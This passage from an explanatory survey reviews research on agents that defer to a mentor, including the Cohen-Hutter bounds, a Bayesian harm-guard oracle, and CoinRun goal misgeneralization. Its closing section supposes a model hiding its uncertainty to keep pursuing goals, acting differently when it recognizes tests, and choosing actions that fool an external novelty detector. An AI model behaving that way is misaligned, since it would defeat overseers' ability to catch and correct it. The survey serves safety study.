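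Take any event E that has never happened and that is not too hard for a program to detect, such as a transfer of a customer's money to a stranger. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w_E

Here w_E is the initial weight of a pessimistic copy of the true world-model, in which reward drops to zero forever once E happens. No past observation can count against the copy until E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it and avoids E. The proof that KL penalties can fail also relies on copies that can't be ruled out beforehand, but in that proof an optimizer exploits them.

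Nobody has to define E or list it in advance, so this is one of the few theorems that apply directly to unforeseen harm. But it also applies to harmless new events, such as the first payment through the new service, which the agent therefore leaves to the mentor. Once the mentor has made one such payment, the theorem no longer restricts payments through that service in general, but it still covers narrower events that haven't happened, such as a payment to a fraudulent account.

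The required pessimism can be extreme. If the copy takes 100 bits to describe and starts with a weight of 2^(−100), keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within about 8 × 10^(−33) of 1. Experience under the mentor can raise the true model's weight, but it can't change the ratio of that weight to the copy's.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The agent would have to track every world-model in an enormous class and find the plan with the best worst-case outcome across the plausible models. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this is feasible only for very simple classes.

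Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied the same caution to imitation. Their imitator considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. It asks for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose it has three models of how careful office staff would free up disk space:

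| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Compress them | 30% | 35% | 34% | 30% |
| Send them to an outside address | 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask the staff | | | | 10% |

This imitator never sends files outside on its own, whereas one that averaged the three models equally would do so 2% of the time. If staff never send files outside, asking them for help won't lead to files being sent either. The guarantee holds as long as the true model of the staff stays among those the imitator considers. If the true model starts with 10% of the weight, and the imitator keeps every model whose weight is at least 0.1% of the total for that model and all likelier ones, the chance that the true model is ever dropped is at most 1%.

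The theorem is much weaker for events that staff would cause rarely rather than never. With the same settings and two possible actions, its limit after one step is below 100% only for events that staff would cause with a probability below roughly 10^(−3,500).

A toy experiment gave better results than the bounds suggest. The imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million possible models of the human adviser. In 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit. But the experiment was designed so that the true adviser was among the models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings no model in the class will match the person exactly. Computing the weights for every program that might describe an office worker is also infeasible.

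### A limit on harm for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate guard that estimates the probability of harm before each action. The guard considers several theories of the world. If only one theory is right, a majority vote among them can hide a correct warning, so the guard uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory that is still plausible.

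The guard ranks theories by their weight given the data. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories, and reports the highest probability of harm among those it keeps. For a proposed payment, the theories might look like this:

| Theory | Weight | Share of weight so far | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page works like earlier ones | 60% | 100% | 0.01% |
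| Page adds a small fee | 30% | 33% | 0.02% |
| Page may charge twice | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Page is fraudulent | 1% | 1% | 90% |

The guard drops the last theory and reports 5% when α = 5%, but it keeps all four theories and reports 90% when α = 0.5%. A simple weighted average would be about 1.4%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true probability of harm at any step. The data need not be i.i.d. At 95% confidence, α = 0.5% is low enough only if the true theory started with more than 10% of the weight. The theorem does not apply if the new service works in a way that none of the theories describes.

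The theories also have to represent harm correctly. As long as records are accurate, a theory that defines harm as "harm occurred" fits the data as well as one that defines it as "harm was recorded". If α is low enough, the guard keeps both theories, so it can still flag an action that would cause harm and hide it.

In a simulation, Bengio and colleagues gave an agent ten actions with uncertain rewards and ended the run with an explosion if a reward was too high. A guard with a low α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With a medium α, the guard did about as well as one that used the weighted average. With a high α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The researchers list overcaution and the amount of computation needed to find the weights among the problems to solve before such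 a guard is practical.

### Do systems notice what is new?

Experiments on goal misgeneralization suggest that recognizing novelty is hard even in simple games. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always next to the right-hand wall during training, so an agent that heads for the wall is rewarded just like one that heads for the coin. When the coin later appears elsewhere, the screen still looks ordinary, but the agent may run straight past the coin.

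Benjamin Plaut, who led the work on learning with a mentor, and colleagues tested whether agents in CoinRun and a maze game could recognize such changes and ask for help. Sophisticated novelty detectors were ineffective. A simple rule of asking for help after working on a level for a while without solving it did better. That rule is useful when failure means getting stuck, but it would miss an agent that finishes on time after paying the wrong account.

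On familiar kinds of task, a language model's confidence may help it decide when to abstain or ask for help. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated* (2025) found that training a base model into a chat model distorts its probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but that they still help separate right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't show that confidence drops in situations unlike anything in training.

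*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested whether agents that use language models are safer when told they can quit. By default, the agents tended to act even when danger was present. The researchers added an instruction saying that the agent could quit, and should do so if it couldn't rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Developers therefore have good reason to use the instruction, but an average improvement on a benchmark doesn't put an upper limit on how often an agent will fail to quit in a new situation.

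### Conditions outside the theorems

The theorems on asking for help guarantee at most that the agent will be about as safe as its mentor. The predecessor would be a cheap mentor, but it hasn't seen the new payment service either. Human mentors might also approve a fraudulent page, and they have limited time. If 10,000 payment tasks arrive on the first day, reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI in applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

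In these models the mentor chooses the action, which is safer than having the mentor approve a plan the agent has written. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who would never cause a complicated failure by accident might still not recognize the steps leading to it in an agent's plan.

The agent also needs a safe way to wait. Leaving a refund undecided for an hour usually does little harm, but a delayed payment can miss a deadline, and some tasks are dangerous to leave half finished. The developer can reduce these risks by having the agent ask before it starts, and by building tasks so that the agent can pause or undo each step. The guarantee has to account for any harm that waiting causes.

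Finally, the signal that triggers a request for help has to be trustworthy. In the theorems, a fixed algorithm decides when to ask. If the successor reports its own uncertainty instead, it may be overconfident, or it may hide its uncertainty because asking for help would stop it from pursuing its goals. A model that can recognize tests could ask for help readily in tests and rarely in real use, so good test results wouldn't show that it asks when it should after deployment.

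The developer can compute the signal outside the model, using a separate detector. But a successor trained to finish tasks without interruption may learn to choose actions that the detector wrongly scores as familiar. Bengio and colleagues say they haven't solved a similar problem, in which an agent finds loopholes in a learned estimate of risk.
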